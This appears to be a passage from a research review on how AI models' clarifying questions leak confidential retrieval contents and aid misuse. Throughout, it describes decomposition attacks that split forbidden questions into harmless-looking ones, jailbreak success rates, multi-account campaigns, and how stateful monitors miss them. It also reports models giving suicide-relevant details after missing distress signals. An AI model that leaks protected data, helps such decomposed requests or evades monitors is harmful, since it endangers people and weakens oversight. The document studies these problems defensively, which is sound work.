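| *WildSEEK* | A fail, if it narrows the search considerably |

Only *WildSEEK* comes close to checking what the question discloses, and its rule was written for replies in general.

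The rubrics in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* also favour clarifying questions outside the over-refusal test. The test of harmful requests passes any reply that gives no practical help towards harm, which includes nearly every question. In the test of whether models give in to users who insist on a false claim, a clarifying question is "NEVER a 'fail'", provided that it doesn't endorse the claim. As worded, these rubrics could give a model that only asked questions an almost perfect score on three of the benchmark's four tests. It would fail the fourth, which requires it to carry out instructions.

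That model would be useless, and nobody is likely to build it. But the same gap lets a model improve its scores by asking questions when it should answer or refuse, and none of the three tests checks whether those questions name an accepted purpose.

A benchmark could check for all three leaks, though each needs different information. To detect when a question names an option the user hadn't mentioned, a grader has to compare the question with the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth's grader received only the model's reply, so it could not have distinguished a new option from one the user had already mentioned.

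Confirming a guess is harder to detect, because a single conversation may look innocent. A tester would have to send many similar requests, only some of them on a restricted subject, and see whether the model asks questions mainly about those.

To detect whether a model's question names a purpose the model will accept, the tester has to continue the conversation. Simulated users would each claim one of the purposes the question suggests, and the tester would compare the answers they get with the answer given to a user who claims none. CarryOnBench already has simulated users who explain their reasons over several messages, so it could run this check if those users took their reasons from the model's questions.

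## Clarifying questions drawn from confidential records

Some assistants search a collection of documents before they reply (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). If the collection includes confidential files, the assistant's questions can reveal what is in them, even if it never shows anyone the files. *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification* (Larooij, 2026) describes this problem for an assistant that helps people request government records.

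Freedom-of-information laws let people ask for such records, and officials who know the files often contact requesters to narrow broad requests. Larooij considers giving this job to an assistant, which would need to search the files first because a general language model knows little about what one ministry holds. Larooij compares the official to a librarian who asks a visitor interested in ancient history, "Greeks or Romans?" The question reminds the visitor of a Babylonian king. It does no harm because all the books are on open shelves, but an official also has to guard the files.

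Earlier research on RAG mainly studied what an assistant's answers reveal. In Larooij's setting, people learn from "what the system asks rather than what it answers".

Suppose a town council has an assistant for residents who want its records. The council is privately discussing the sale of the swimming pool, and one confidential file covers the talks. A resident asks for records about the pool. The assistant searches every file, including the confidential one, and asks, "Are you interested in the repairs or the sale?" The council can still refuse to release the file, but the resident now knows about the sale. If the resident had already heard a rumour that the pool might be sold, the question would confirm it.

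The assistant can leak confidential information without mentioning the sale. Suppose it asks "Which year?" only when it finds files from more than one year, and all the public files on the pool date from 2019. A resident who knows both facts and gets the question can tell that there is a confidential file from another year. The number of questions can also be a clue to how many files there are, if the assistant keeps asking until only a few match.

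Suppose, using invented figures, that the resident thinks there is a 10% chance of a sale. The assistant mentions a sale in 90% of conversations if the file exists, and in 5% if it doesn't, because councils do sell pools and a model sometimes guesses. The question is therefore 18 times as likely with the file as without it, which raises the odds of a sale from 1:9 to 2:1. The resident's belief rises from 10% to 67%, a gain of about 1.8 bits by Glukhov and colleagues' formula. To protect the file, the council has to make the question almost equally likely whether or not the file exists.

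### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Governments faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. In March 1975, several news organisations reported that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, officially a private research ship, belonged to the US government. Unredacted's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014) reports that the CIA built it with help from the businessman Howard Hughes to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine. Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, asked the CIA for its records of attempts to keep the story out of the press, but the agency would not say whether it had any.

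Phillippi sued, and the case reached the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), Judge Wright compared her to someone who asks for a document that says either "Yes, we have records" or "No", and is not allowed to see it. The CIA was treating whether it had records as a secret.

People now call this reply a Glomar response. The ACLU of D.C., a civil liberties group, explains that either a yes or a no can disclose a protected fact. In this case, a yes would have tied the ship to the CIA.

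The agency also has to give the reply when it has nothing to hide. Suppose it receives requests about 100 ships and has a secret interest in three. If it refuses to comment on those three and says "no records" about the rest, its refusals identify the three. If it also refuses for 27 of the others, each refusal still raises the chance of a secret interest in that ship from 3% to 10%. The refusals reveal nothing only if it refuses all 100 requests, and then 97 requesters never learn that the agency had no records on their ships. Likewise, if the council's assistant asks about a sale only when a building is for sale, its question reveals that the building is for sale.

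The 1976 decision supports the Glomar response less than its fame suggests. Phillippi accepted that an agency might sometimes refuse to say whether records exist, so the court didn't rule on that. It sent the case back, holding that the CIA first had to explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as possible. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that a separate statute already exempted the CIA from such disclosures. The Carter administration then dropped the refusal and acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977, according to the D.C. Circuit's later opinion in the same dispute, *Phillippi v. CIA*.

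By then the government had already disclosed part of the secret, its ownership of the ship, in a tax case in Los Angeles. A careful reply in one place achieves little if the same fact appears in another. Similarly, the council's assistant could ask neutral questions and still reveal the sale if its screen showed "4 files found" when the public catalogue lists three.

Courts have distinguished between rumours and an agency's own statements. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected a Glomar response about drone strikes because the CIA had acknowledged having such records, as EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) reports. In an earlier case about a partnership between Google and the National Security Agency, the court accepted a Glomar response despite widespread news coverage. An assistant can reasonably make the same distinction. Even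 if people are already gossiping about the pool, the council's own assistant can still do harm by mentioning a sale, because that would officially confirm the rumour. Once the council has announced the sale, avoiding the subject only makes the assistant less useful.

The uniform reply is easy to abuse. The ACLU of D.C. argues in *Connell v. CIA* that a Glomar response lets an agency defeat a request without explaining why the contents need protection, and that the CIA uses it more and more. A council could likewise make its assistant's questions vague to protect a confidential negotiation or to hide an embarrassing report, and residents would have trouble telling which.

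### When a refusal reveals a salary

Database researchers found the same leak in systems that answer questions about groups but keep individual figures secret. In these systems, a program called an auditor blocks any question whose answer would expose one person's figure.

Suppose the database holds the salaries of Anna, Ben and Carla. Someone asks for the highest of the three and learns that it is £50,000. They then ask for the higher of Anna's and Ben's. If that is also £50,000, the answer doesn't reveal anyone's exact salary, so the auditor gives it. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that Carla earns £50,000, so the auditor refuses. But since the auditor refuses only in that case, the refusal also reveals that Carla earns £50,000.

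*Query Auditing*, a university lecture by Shmatikov, includes examples in which an auditor's refusal to answer helps expose confidential figures. In one, someone who knows that three figures add up to 15 asks for the highest. The auditor refuses, which it would do only if the highest were 5, so all three must be 5. In another, the figures lie between 0 and 100 and the auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two. They must both be very low or both very high, since only then would the sum reveal them. The auditor then gives an answer that looks safe, that the second and third figures add up to 50. This rules out high values, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

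Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a remedy in *Simulatable auditing*. The auditor must use only the questions so far and its previous answers, not the secret figures, to decide whether to answer. The person asking has the same information and could predict the decision, so they learn nothing new from it.

After revealing that the highest salary is 5, this kind of auditor considers every answer it might have to give about Anna and Ben. Some of those answers would expose Carla's salary, so it refuses, whatever the salaries are. This denies honest users some harmless answers. If each of the three is equally likely to earn the most, the true answer would have been harmless two times in three.

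A less strict alternative is to let refusals reveal some information and keep track of it. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that works out everything a refusal reveals and accounts for it when judging later questions. This is possible for sums and maximums, where the possible values form a well-defined set. It is hard to see how an assistant could do the same for everything a resident might infer from a sentence about a swimming pool.

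### Would the assistant have asked anyway?

The Glomar response and the blind auditor both work because the reply doesn't depend on the secret. Likewise, a clarifying question discloses nothing about a file if the assistant would have asked it without that file. A developer can test this by removing the file and running the same conversation again. Since a language model's wording varies, the developer has to run both versions many times and compare how often each question appears.

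The simplest way to follow the rule is to ask everyone the same open question, such as "What would you like to know about the pool?", but this gives no help to residents who don't know what records exist.

A fixed list of options avoids some of that. The assistant could ask the same question about every council building: "Are you interested in repairs, staffing, finances or ownership?" A resident curious about the pool's future might choose ownership, but that option also appears for the library and the fire station, so its presence doesn't indicate a sale.

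The assistant could also write its questions from public files alone and leave the confidential files to an official who reviews the request later. Its questions could then be as specific as the public files allow. This fails a resident who wants information from a confidential file that the council could release in part, because nothing in the conversation would point to that file.

Whichever method the council chooses has to apply to the whole conversation. What the assistant finds in a confidential file mustn't lead it to ask more questions or stop sooner.

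The rule also fails when many records reveal the same secret. Suppose the talks have produced 200 confidential emails instead of one file. If the developer removes any one of them, the assistant still asks about the sale, so every email passes the test even though the question reveals the sale. To keep the sale secret, the developer would have to remove all 200 at once, which would require knowing beforehand that the sale was the secret. Larooij therefore makes defining what is sensitive the first task, which could be a passage, a document or a whole collection.

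### Hiding a file in a group

Larooij doubts that telling a language model to keep a secret will work for long, because users can trick models into ignoring instructions. Larooij instead proposes two ways to build the protection into the search, so that the model has less to give away.

One approach borrows from *k-anonymity*, a standard for releasing personal data in which each person's record is indistinguishable from others in a group. Before any search, the system would replace each document with a more general description, such as a topic or label, shared by at least k other documents. With k set to 10, the file on the pool might be labelled "council property", along with leases, boundary disputes and a complaint about a hedge. The assistant would see only the label and ask, "Are you interested in council property?"

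Having many similar documents may help. *DCMI (2025)*, a study of how to detect documents in a RAG database, treats them as interference that makes detection less reliable.

Grouping files under a shared label gives less protection against someone who already knows of other files in the group. Suppose the system uses a label only when at least 11 files share it, and a local journalist knows of ten public files on council property. If the assistant uses that label, the journalist can infer that an eleventh file exists. Grouping also doesn't protect a secret that all the files in a group share. If the 200 emails about the sale form their own group, no single email stands out, but an accurate label for the group would reveal the sale.

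As k rises, honest users have more files to look through. The label a resident picks might leave 11 files at a low k and 101 at a higher one. At some point the question is no more useful than an open one, which would have needed no search.

### Adding noise to the search

Larooij's other proposal draws on *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can change what an outsider sees. Applied to a clarifying question, it requires that

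chance of the question with the file ≤ e^ε × chance of the question without it + δ

and that the same holds with "with" and "without" swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If δ is 0, then e^ε is the most by which the question can multiply anyone's odds that the file exists. This holds whatever else they know, which k-anonymity can't promise.

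| ε | Most a question can multiply the odds | A 10% belief can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

The council's original assistant, which multiplied the odds by 18, would meet the standard with ε set to 3. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) reviews five differentially private RAG systems. Three of them operate mainly at an ε of about 10, which is roughly where the methods start to give useful answers. Zhang found no justification for that value based on how people would use the systems. A guarantee at that level would permit the question that gave away the sale.

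*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method close to Larooij's idea. The system scores each document for relevance, adds a random amount to each score and passes on the documents that then rank highest. According to the paper, this achieves differential privacy for each document.

Zhang's analysis suggests that randomness can't hide a file's existence, at least if users can recognise the documents. A search can never return a file that isn't in the collection, so if a recognisable file appears even once, users know it exists. The same applies to a detail that the assistant could only have got from the file. If it asks, "Do you mean the hotel's offer of 12 March?", it reveals the offer even if it would have asked something else nine times out of ten.

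For noise to hide a file, the assistant must sometimes ask the same question when the file doesn't exist. Suppose it mentions a sale in 60% of conversations if there is a file and in 30% if there isn't. The question then only doubles the odds that a file exists, so a resident who thought this 10% likely would now think it 18% likely. Larooij argues that such noise may be acceptable because a clarifying question, unlike an answer, doesn't have to state facts. But many residents would take a question about "the sale" as a fact, especially from the council's assistant. With no sale planned, 30% of those who asked about the pool would hear a false rumour. Asking about "ownership" every time would do less damage and protect the file completely.

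Noise also protects less as replies accumulate. If the assistant mentioned a sale to five residents and they compare notes, the odds double five times, which raises a 10% belief to 78%. More generally, Zhang points out that a limit of ε on one reply allows up to 100 × ε over 100 replies, so the figure for a single reply is a poor guide to how much a service reveals over a year. The council could avoid this by having the assistant pick a question about the pool once, at random, and use it for everybody, because repeating it reveals nothing more.

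### What experiments have found

Larooij's paper sets out a research plan and tests neither defence. The most closely related experiments test whether an outsider can tell from an assistant's answers that a particular document is in its private database. They measure success by AUC, the chance that a detection method gives a higher score to a document that is in the database than to one that isn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

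*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a database of about 200,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. Without protection, a published detection method reached an AUC of about 0.6. The paper's differentially private system, at an ε of 10, lowered the AUC to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Zhang's survey combines this result with one for an earlier system and gives ranges of 0.61 to 0.66 without protection and 0.45 to 0.53 with it.

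Zhang, who worked on both systems, warns against reading too much into these scores. An ε of 10 would allow an AUC of up to 0.99995, so the low scores show only that the methods tested failed on the documents tested. The documents outside the database may also have differed in content from those inside, so the scores may partly measure that difference.

A later paper, *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), supports the warning. Its method reached an AUC of up to 0.991 on public collections of scientific and medical texts, compared with 0.915 for the method that Wu and colleagues had defended against. With one of the models tested, the AUC stayed at around 0.90 under every defence tried, including one that adds noise to the model's output. That defence may differ from Wu and colleagues' system, which also limits how often it uses each document, so the two results don't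 directly conflict. Programs meant to detect such attempts did badly, with one catching only about 6% of the messages and another wrongly flagging up to 88% of innocent ones.

In these experiments, the outsider already has a copy of the document and wants to know whether the database contains it too. Confirming that it does can endanger a patient whose record someone has obtained, or an official whose leaked memo a journalist wants to authenticate. The resident who asked about the pool had no document or suspicion to confirm, and learned the confidential information just by reading the clarifying question. A low AUC is weak evidence that a system prevents that kind of leak.

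Wu and colleagues give each document a privacy budget that limits how much the system can draw on it. In their main tests, the system retires a document after a single use. This lets it answer 100 questions within a total ε of 10, whereas applying an earlier method separately to each question needed a total ε of more than 1,000 for similar quality. But if someone asks the same question twice, the second answer may be worse because the best documents have already been retired.

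Documents disappear sooner the more popular they are, so a public archive would first lose the files people ask about most. By Zhang's calculation, a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of surviving about 70 questions, while one relevant to a quarter of questions is more likely than not to be gone after three. Wu and colleagues suggest the system could reuse its old answers, which would help with repeated questions.

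*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would suit clarifying questions better. The system finds the 80 most relevant documents and has a model answer the user's question from each one separately. It counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word and picks the most common words. A model then writes the final reply from those words and the user's question, without seeing the documents.

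Removing one document can change each word's count by at most one. So if the count of the least common word on the list is more than two above that of the next most common word, the list would be the same without any single document. This condition is a numerical form of the rule for clarifying questions. The system adds noise when it checks the condition, because the result could itself reveal something, as the auditor's refusal did. If the check fails, the model replies without using the database. An assistant built this way could ask a specific question when many files support it and an open one otherwise.

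The gain in quality was modest. Tang, Wang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of two public quiz collections, using Wikipedia in place of a private database. On one collection, a small Llama model scored 21.7 out of 100 with no documents, 22.6 with ε set to 2 and 25.2 with ε set to 8. With ε set to 1, the documents generally didn't help. Larger models used the keywords better. Clarifying questions might need less detail than quiz answers and so lose less quality, but nobody seems to have measured this.

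Revealing keywords that many files share is safe only if the secret is confined to a single file. The approach suits a hospital, which wants to hide each patient while revealing what is common to many. It would work badly for the council, because "sale" would be among the most common words in the 200 emails. Even in a hospital, one patient may have several records. Zhang calculates that for a patient with 20 records, a guarantee of ε = 10 per record becomes at best ε = 200 for the patient under the general rule, which is no protection.

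Another option in Zhang's survey is for the archive to use its whole privacy budget once, to generate artificial documents that resemble the real ones under a differential privacy limit. The assistant searches only the artificial documents, so people can ask as many questions as they like without weakening the guarantee, but no user can find anything those documents leave out. That may be acceptable if the assistant only has to find out roughly what people want, since an official can search the real files afterwards.

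Testing these ideas on clarifying questions would require few new methods. Arzanipour and colleagues define detection as a game in which a coin toss decides whether a document comes from inside or outside the database, and a player guesses which after seeing the document and the assistant's answer. For Larooij's assistant, the player would see its clarifying question instead of an answer. With the council's original assistant, a player who guessed "inside" whenever the assistant mentioned a sale would be right 92.5% of the time. Larooij suggests judging usefulness by whether the clarified request finds better documents, and names two collections, Avocado and SARA, that already have labels for relevance and sensitivity.

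Small leaks would take many conversations to detect. A tester would need about 1,600 conversations with a file and another 1,600 without it to reliably detect that an assistant asks a question 55% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Simulated users could supply these conversations, but the tester would have to repeat this for every secret in the archive.

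## Harm assembled over many messages, and how it is detected

A clarifying question that reveals almost nothing by itself can matter as part of a series, because each reply lets the user make a narrower request. Suppose a library has 1,024 boxes of papers and has promised not to tell anyone which box holds the mill owner's letters. A visitor asks for papers about the mill. The librarian, who knows where the letters are, asks, "Do you mean the ones upstairs?" The visitor says yes, and the librarian asks, "Along the north wall?" If each question rules out half of the remaining boxes, the visitor knows which box holds the letters after ten questions.

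Anyone reviewing those questions one at a time would find little to object to. By the formula of Glukhov and colleagues, the first leaks 0.002 bits, because the visitor's belief in the right box rises only from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512. The eighth still leaks only 0.25 bits. The ten scores add up to about 2 bits, but scoring the conversation as a whole gives 10, so a tester who added up the separate scores would understate the leak fivefold. The formula gives little weight to a belief that is still low, so the early questions score almost nothing even though the later ones depend on them.

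Answers can add up in the same way. In multi-turn elicitation, a user obtains over several messages what an assistant would refuse to give in one. In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to press reports quoted by Brown and colleagues, he had asked ChatGPT about ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question many people ask with no bad intentions, but he had not directly asked how to build a bomb.

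### A test with hard, forbidden questions

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. In its scenario, a misuser has a weak model that runs on their own computer and refuses nothing, and access to a company's strong model, which refuses harmful requests. The misuser asks the strong model questions that look harmless, and the weak model puts the answers together. The defender can see everything that one account sends to the strong model, and wants to stop the misuser without disturbing other users.

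A question is useful for this test only if the weak model can't answer it and the strong model could but won't. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidates and applied three filters:

- Three capable models that seldom refuse had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- Two weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

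Fifty biology questions and 15 cybersecurity questions remained after filtering. The second filter avoids the main fault that had been found in WMDP. But agreement between models is used in place of a correct answer, and three models can make the same mistake.

The table shows how many of the biology questions the misuser got right with help from four of the seven strong models tested. The third column gives the best result from four kinds of jailbreak.

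| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Through harmless-looking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted direct requests and jailbreaks far better than the others. But it answered about half of the harmless-looking questions, and those answers still helped the misuser reach 50.6%.

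The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates the danger, though. The questions are multiple choice and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that always refuses scores worse than one that guesses. A fairer baseline is the weak model's score when it answered its own harmless-looking questions, which was between 27.6% and 33.2%. GPT-5 added roughly 20 percentage points to that, which is still a serious failure for a model that had refused nearly every question. The gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller.

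These results cover only answers. The strong model never has to ask what the user means, so the benchmark doesn't measure how clarifying questions would have affected the results. Such a question could have helped the misuser by suggesting what to ask next, or helped the defender by getting a careless misuser to admit the purpose. The weak model is also a rough substitute for a person, who would bring other knowledge and might give up sooner.

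### Judging a user's messages together

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a defender could spot the misuser. They measured success by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

Llama Guard, a standard safety filter, checked one message at a time and scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the harmless-looking questions. After the researchers trained it on examples of both, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76. So even a filter trained on this kind of misuse does noticeably worse when the individual messages look innocent.

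The alternative is stateful monitoring, which judges a user's messages together. The simplest version rereads only the latest messages, so it misses earlier evidence once the user has sent enough ordinary ones. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, however old, and had a model judge them as a set. This raised the trained Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because seeing how separate questions fit together takes more reasoning than recognising a single bad one.

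The accuracy of the flags is less encouraging. The next table shows how often a flag was correct when the researchers set each detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Harmful share of a misuser's messages | Correct flags, one message at a time | Correct flags, stored messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Keeping the most suspicious messages prevented accuracy from collapsing as harmful messages became rarer. One column probably counts messages and the other counts users, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Even with the better method, about six in seven flags were wrong.

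That is partly because the test was realistically hard. The harmless messages came from WMDP questions, which are also about biology and computer security, so the detector had to tell a misuser from someone like a student revising for a virology exam, which is much harder than telling a misuser from someone who wants a recipe.

This design has a gap when the assistant asks clarifying questions, because the monitor stored only what users wrote. If an assistant asks, "Do you mean the first approach or the second?" and the user replies "the second", the stored message is two harmless words, and all the dangerous content is in the question. A monitor needs to store each question with its reply, or short answers to leading questions will look harmless.

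*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026) gives developers a larger set of conversations for testing monitors. One part has 582 harmful tasks split into steps and 583 ordinary tasks with the same structure. The harmful conversations average about 30 messages and the ordinary ones about 28, so a monitor can't do well from length alone. A harder version mixes in ordinary messages. The paper reports that 94 of the 582 harmful conversations in this version contain two nearly identical user messages in a row, which a monitor might learn to recognise instead of the harm.

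### Several accounts and several models

All this assumes that the company can connect a person's messages. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone can spread them across several accounts. They reply that extra accounts take time and money, that switching between them may itself look unusual, and that AI companies could check customers' identities as banks do.

In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers who targeted about thirty organisations split their operation into small tasks and gave them to Claude as what looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

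Some of the same researchers have since built a monitor that works across accounts, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary monitor first scores each conversation for suspicion. The system then groups similar conversations, even if they come from different accounts. When a group has enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Because that last step is rare, about 99% of requests have almost no delay.

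To test the new monitor, the researchers had a weaker model direct several copies of GPT-5.2 on computer security exercises, with no copy knowing the overall aim. The weaker model solved none of the hardest exercises alone and 36.7% to 40.0% with this help. The researchers then hid the conversations among ten times as many harmless ones. The new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of the campaigns, depending on its settings, and wrongly interrupted 2.35% to 3.09% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75.0% of the campaigns and wrongly interrupted 2.72% of the harmless conversations.

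The improvement is real but modest, and it shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. This is a concern because a large company handles far more traffic than the test included. The ordinary monitor's 75% also overstates its performance, because a campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even a late one. The new monitor intervened about 30% earlier, which may matter more than its higher catch rate, since a misuser stopped near the end already has most of what they wanted.

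Brown, Bhargav and colleagues spent two months trying to defeat their own monitor and found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse similar wording on different accounts. The same method might detect people sharing an acceptable purpose that a clarifying question revealed, though nobody seems to have tested this. If an assistant tells one user that it helps novelists, and forty new accounts then claim to be writing the same novel, the monitor should group those claims together.

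No company can see what its users ask another company's model, or a model on their own computers. How much this matters depends on how good the other model is. Brown and colleagues (2025) repeated their experiment with better open models in place of the weak one. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the biology questions both with and without GPT-5's help, so neither GPT-5's safeguards nor any monitoring of GPT-5 would make a difference on these questions to someone with a similar model. Help from Gemini 2.5 still raised Qwen's score by 12 points. As open models improve, monitoring by the leading companies protects mainly against misuse that needs their best models.

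### What the developers' own tests measure

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI reported that expert human testers, using several messages, got harmful replies to more than 70% of a set of requests. The defences they faced stopped over 90% of automated single-message attacks. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards had become harder to bypass, though every system it tested was still vulnerable in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

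Developers now publish results for whole conversations. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes tests in which its policy experts write a profile of a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately from start to finish. The results for suicide and self-harm show how different this method is from testing single messages.

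| Model | Harmless replies to single risky messages | Appropriate conversations, no system prompt | Appropriate conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65% | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.21% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |

Having more chances to make a mistake in a conversation can't easily explain the whole drop. If each of Sonnet 5's replies independently had a 98.8% chance of being acceptable, it would take about 38 replies for the chance of a conversation with no unacceptable replies to fall to 63%. The simulated users were probably harder to handle than the single messages, and "appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless". The margins of error are too wide to rank most of these models, but the system prompt clearly affected Sonnet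 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic encourages other developers to add similar instructions.

Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found that Sonnet 5 detected early signs of distress about as often as Sonnet 4.6 but was less consistent in acting on them later. For example, a user might mention losing a job and, several messages later, ask for a fact that could be relevant to a method of suicide. Sonnet 5 gave such details more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, although Anthropic says the system prompt on Claude.ai reduces the problem. The same weakness would make a clarifying question useless if a model asked about purpose, got a worrying reply and then failed to take it into account later.

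In the cybersecurity conversations, Sonnet 5 more often asked what a requested item was for before starting work, whereas Sonnet 4.6 tended to help step by step until something clearly harmful came up. Anthropic counts this change as an improvement, and the earlier timing surely is one, because a question at the start can prevent help that a later refusal can't take back. But the published score covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether users learned from the questions which purpose to claim, or how much help they then got by claiming a false one.

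The experts did notice that Sonnet 5 had become more likely to suggest a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned, usually depression, and slightly more likely to volunteer calorie estimates in conversations about disordered eating. Both are close to naming an option. They appear in the card as observations, without a count.

Anthropic's later cards report little change. Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, though its replies on harm-reduction topics were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5. OpenAI's safe-completion scores for GPT-6 Astra's longer conversations can't isolate the effect of a clarifying question either.

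The developers already have what they need to measure that effect. They could run each simulated user against the model twice, once with the model's own clarifying questions and once with those questions replaced by a neutral one, such as "Can you tell me more?" If the user obtained more forbidden help in the first run, the wording of the model's questions would be the likely cause.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

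Because misuse is rare, even a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3% can interrupt far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million belong to an attack, and that a monitor catches 85 of them and wrongly interrupts 2.5% of the rest. It would interrupt about 25,000 harmless conversations, or 294 for each one it correctly interrupted. A company can set the monitor to interrupt fewer conversations, but the monitor will then miss more attacks.

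The mistakes would also fall unevenly. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues drew their harmless conversations from ordinary programming and web tasks, so the test provides little evidence about people who study security for a living. Their "attacks" were exercises from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. Students learn from these exercises, so a monitor set up this way would stop many of them. The researchers say they treated the exercises as forbidden only to have something realistic to detect, and that they don't believe models should refuse them.

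A researcher's work can also look like misuse because it is thorough. Someone writing a review of a dangerous subject asks dozens of related questions over several weeks, each more specific than the last, and an outsider would expect much the same pattern from a misuser. Verified access helps researchers who can get it, because the company then knows why they are asking.

### Privacy, and what the companies changed

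A company can judge messages as a series only if it, or someone else, stores them. This became a commercial dispute in 2026. Many business customers had agreements under which AI companies deleted their data as soon as a request was complete. On 9 June Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days. It did so because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, show up only when its systems can compare many requests. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

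Customers objected anyway. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, hospitals and law firms said their own confidentiality rules prevented them from using the models, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them. In August OpenAI announced an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented as a direct contrast with Anthropic's policy.

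OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that automatically checks for patterns across related messages. The messages stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any problem, while customers get the full alert and can share the messages if they want to appeal. OpenAI makes an exception for the most serious cases. Its developer documentation says it may withdraw the no-retention option from particular customers, after telling them in writing, and may have people review content that its systems flag.

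Anthropic followed with a similar plan. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated checks run over a moving window of activity and send flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, so for those customers Anthropic temporarily gave up the monitoring it had called necessary.

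Sending flags to the customer makes sense when the misuse comes from a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password, and Anthropic says stolen passwords were involved in some of the misuse it has seen. It works badly when the customer is responsible, because the warning then goes to the suspect. Large banks are unlikely to be planning attacks, so this risk is probably small if Anthropic chooses eligible customers carefully. OpenAI's version handles the problem better because OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on it. Neither announcement gives a false-alarm rate.

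People with personal accounts have no such choice. Anthropic's 30-day rule did not affect them, but only because the company was already keeping their conversations. They are also the most likely to tell a chatbot something they have told nobody else, and some may say less if they know a system searches their messages for patterns.

### Asking after a flag

When a monitor flags a conversation as suspicious, the assistant could ask what the work is for instead of blocking the user or carrying on. For a student or researcher, this is far better than a sudden block, and it gives them a chance to correct a mistaken flag.

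But a misuser who gets twenty straightforward answers and is asked "What are you working on?" only after a flag can infer that the last few messages attracted attention, and roughly which subject did it. As with confidential archives, the question gives nothing away if the assistant would have asked it without the flag. An assistant could ask every user about their purpose at the start of any long technical task, as Sonnet 5 did in some of Anthropic's tests, and let the monitor compare the reply with what follows. If a user says they are repairing an old website and then spends a week on something else, the mismatch is better evidence than any single message could be.
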